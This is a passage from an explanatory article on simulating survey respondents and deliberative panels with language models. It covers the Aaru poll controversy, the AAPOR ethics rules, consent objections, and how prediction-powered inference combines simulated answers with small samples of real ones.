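| After receiving information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority against finishing them. A government that relied on any of the simulations would have received the opposite advice.

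In the reactor simulations, the final results with and without discussion differed by at most nine percentage points. In separate debates on other policy questions, participants often changed their minds, but they did so about as much when they could see only their own earlier statements as when they could also see each other's. The discussions still looked convincing, because participants responded to each other and gave reasons for both sides. The models also gave less weight to an argument when it came from another participant than when it had no named source.

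All the models had learned the real poll's result. To see whether this affected the results, Jang, Min and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, and no model came more than two points closer to the real panel. The test was somewhat unfair to the models, since the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. The researchers suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments that people may want to consider, rather than to predict what the public would decide. They had no record of the panel's arguments, so they couldn't check whether the simulations would leave out important ones.

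### The Aaru poll

According to Mother Jones, firms including Synthetic Users and the large survey company Qualtrics already sell simulated opinion research. Key (2026) reports in *It's kind of like magic* that the company Prime Radiant is developing simulated voters for a British mayoral election, to suggest which topics canvassers could raise on each street.

In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates people, and Key reports that the article did not at first say so. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), Axios's source, states that 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. According to a note at the end, Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data", and this avoids the bias of traditional polls.

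The document gives no margin of error and no comparison with real answers to the same questions. The Pew Research Center's digital twins were off by 12 points on average, and an error of just 3 points could turn 52% into a minority. The document also reports that majorities "in every audience" trust physicians and nurses. Since the overall figures are about 52%, this leaves little room for audiences to differ, which may be another sign that the simulated answers vary too little.

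In July the same project commissioned a poll of 1,001 real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of them said maternal health in America needs to improve. The poll can't confirm or refute Aaru's figures, because the questions were different. The project could easily have included the question about trusting physicians in the July poll and compared the answers.

50+1 (2026), a site that averages political polls, responded to the case by excluding all simulated polls. It pointed out that simulating 50,000 people instead of 500 adds no information about what the public thinks, because all the answers come from the same model. Averaging several polls works because their errors partly cancel out, but simulations from different companies may share errors if they rely on similar models and data. Some may also be based on earlier polls, which an average would count twice.

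The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, states in its *Code of Ethics* (2026) that simulated respondents are not research participants, and that "poll" and "survey" should not refer to data that come mainly from them. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) adds that pollsters should disclose how many human answers an estimate is based on. We expect a fully simulated result such as Aaru's to include no new human answers, although the underlying data may include older ones.

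### The case for simulation

The main attraction of simulated participants is their low cost. Nautilus mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants, compared with an estimated $375,000 with people. At less than 1% of the price, even a poor simulation could be worth using if researchers use it only to decide what to ask people next.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses of simulated people. A researcher can simulate a study to find confusing instructions or errors in the order of questions, or simulate many versions and run only the most promising with people. A mistake in these simulations wastes some effort but doesn't become a false finding about the public.

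Simulated pilot studies can still be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both rates could not tell real effects from absent ones. Simulations may be better at estimating which effects are larger, since simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.85 in one set of experiments and 0.5 in another.

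Stanford University (2025) also lists estimating sample sizes as a use of simulation. This is risky when simulated answers vary too little. In the American example described earlier, relying on them would have produced a survey that was far too small.

Simulation could also help researchers learn about people who are hard to survey, such as political elites and small minorities. Simulated respondents don't get tired or refuse to answer, so questionnaires can be longer. But researchers can't check a simulation of a group they can't reach. Small groups are also likely to be poorly represented in the model's training data.

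### Ethical objections and replies

One objection is that simulations misrepresent people. As discussed earlier, models asked to speak as a member of a minority often answer more like outsiders imitating that minority. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests a partial reply, which is that a group's average judgment is easier to estimate than the full range of its members' judgments. Asking a model only for the average avoids attributing invented views to particular people, but the average may still be wrong.

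Another objection is that the people being simulated have not agreed to take part and have no say. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that replacing participants with language models conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) adds that simulations displace the voices of communities, and questions whether the people whose writing trained the model had any control over this use.

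Defenders can reply that ordinary surveys also leave almost everyone out, since a poll of 1,000 American adults asks fewer than one in 200,000 of them. But a good random sample gives everyone a chance of being asked, and those asked can refuse, change their minds or give an unexpected answer. Consent is easier to arrange for digital twins, because a person can agree to have one, inspect its answers and correct them.

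How serious the objection is depends on why someone wants the answers. A company that wants to know which drink will sell needs only an accurate prediction. A government that consults citizens is also supposed to give them influence over the decision, and even a perfectly accurate simulation wouldn't do that. People might reasonably object to a law made after consulting only simulations of them, even if the simulations gave the same answers they would have given.

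Simulated opinions can also be out of date. Pew's twins still approved of President Trump after many of his real supporters had stopped. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) discusses the danger of "value lock-in", which arises because models encode the attitudes in their training data at a particular time. Prime Radiant says its model can take in new data every day, but new data help only if they show how opinions have changed, and that information usually comes from asking people.

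This should matter less for lasting values than for opinions on current events. But if simulated answers are used to guide policy or train later models, values could keep their influence long after people have abandoned them.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Researchers don't have to choose between simulated and real respondents. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied it to simulated people. To estimate average opinion, a researcher would:

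1. Interview a random sample of people.
2. Simulate an answer for each person interviewed, using their profile.
3. Simulate answers for a much larger set of profiles from the same population, such as census records.
4. Use the difference between the two simulated averages to adjust the real one.

The formula is:

corrected average = real average + λ × (simulated average for the population − simulated average for the people interviewed)

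Suppose 48% of the people interviewed favour a policy. The model predicts 68% support among those same people and 70% in the whole population. The model overestimates support by about 20 points, but this error is in both simulated averages, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The two-point difference suggests that, by chance, the sample contains slightly too many people of the kinds who tend to oppose the policy. If λ is 1, the corrected estimate is 50%.

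The number λ (lambda) sets how much the simulation can change the result. The original method used λ = 1, which can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone when predictions are poor. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones, and *r* is the correlation across people between their simulated and real answers, then with unlimited simulations the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − *r*) times that of the survey alone. This is an improvement only if *r* is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.21, a survey of 1,000 people combined with the simulation would be no more precise than a survey of 633 people without it.

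*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by choosing λ from the data. When real and simulated answers vary equally, the best λ is simply *r*, so the method almost ignores a model that predicts individuals badly. The variance then falls to 1 − *r*² of the original, and a sample of *n* real people is as informative as a larger one:

effective sample = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation with individuals' answers | Increase in effective sample | 1,000 interviews become equivalent to |
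|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.08% | 1,001 |
| 0.21 | 5% | 1,046 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1,333 |
| 0.71 | 100% | about 2,000 |

The first correlation is the best that language models achieved within European countries in the main conditions of the test described earlier. The second is from a regression trained on real answers. The digital twins based on more than 500 earlier answers had a correlation of 0.20, which would add about 4%.

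The size of the gain therefore depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If it can't tell one citizen from another, it adds nothing to a survey in that country, even if it gets every national average right. It can still help when its averages are badly wrong, as long as it correctly predicts which people are more likely to agree.

### How much real surveys gain

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on two opinion questions and a survey of how much people eat, with 100 real answers for each. Simulations alone had average errors of 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%.

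Almost all of this improvement came from the 100 real people. When the model had only demographic and other background attributes, the correction increased the effective sample by an average of 4%, so the result was about as precise as interviewing 104 people without simulation. The largest gain, 14%, was for the diet survey, where the prompts included what each person had eaten before. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample shrank by about a third or more. Krsteski and colleagues also found that when few real answers are available, it is better to use most of them for the correction than for training the model.

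In a test on moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 language-model predictions to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions, according to Hullman and colleagues. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions.

Wei and Zhu (2026) compared language models with statistical models trained on real answers in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. They used 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 measures from a national health survey. They took the profiles for the simulated answers from census data on more than three million people.

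| Average increase in effective sample | Opinions | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 6.5% | 9.8% |

In an opinion survey of 3,544 people, the best language model added the equivalent of about 100 respondents, and the best statistical model added the equivalent of about 270. The gains were usually smaller for estimates of how opinions differ between groups, such as men and women of the same age and education.

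Language models are more useful for questions that nobody has answered before. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual ratings, which would increase the effective sample size by up to 24%. But health is closely related to age and income, and most opinions are harder to predict.

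Even a gain of a few percent may justify the extra work in a large national survey, where each interview is expensive and simulated answers cost little, but it may not in a small study. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes another way to save money, by deciding before the survey starts how to divide a fixed number of human answers among the questions. Questions that a model predicts well would need fewer human answers.

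Like ordinary weighting, the correction can't fix the bias that arises when people who refuse to take part hold different views from those who agree. It is also unreliable for groups with very few respondents, so it helps little with the minorities who are hardest to survey.

Finally, the method corrects averages but not the individual simulated people. In the example with options X and Y, a researcher could use it to estimate each group's average strength of preference and correctly find that Y has more support by that measure. But the method of equal shares requires knowing which projects each voter supports, and adjusting the averages can't provide that information.
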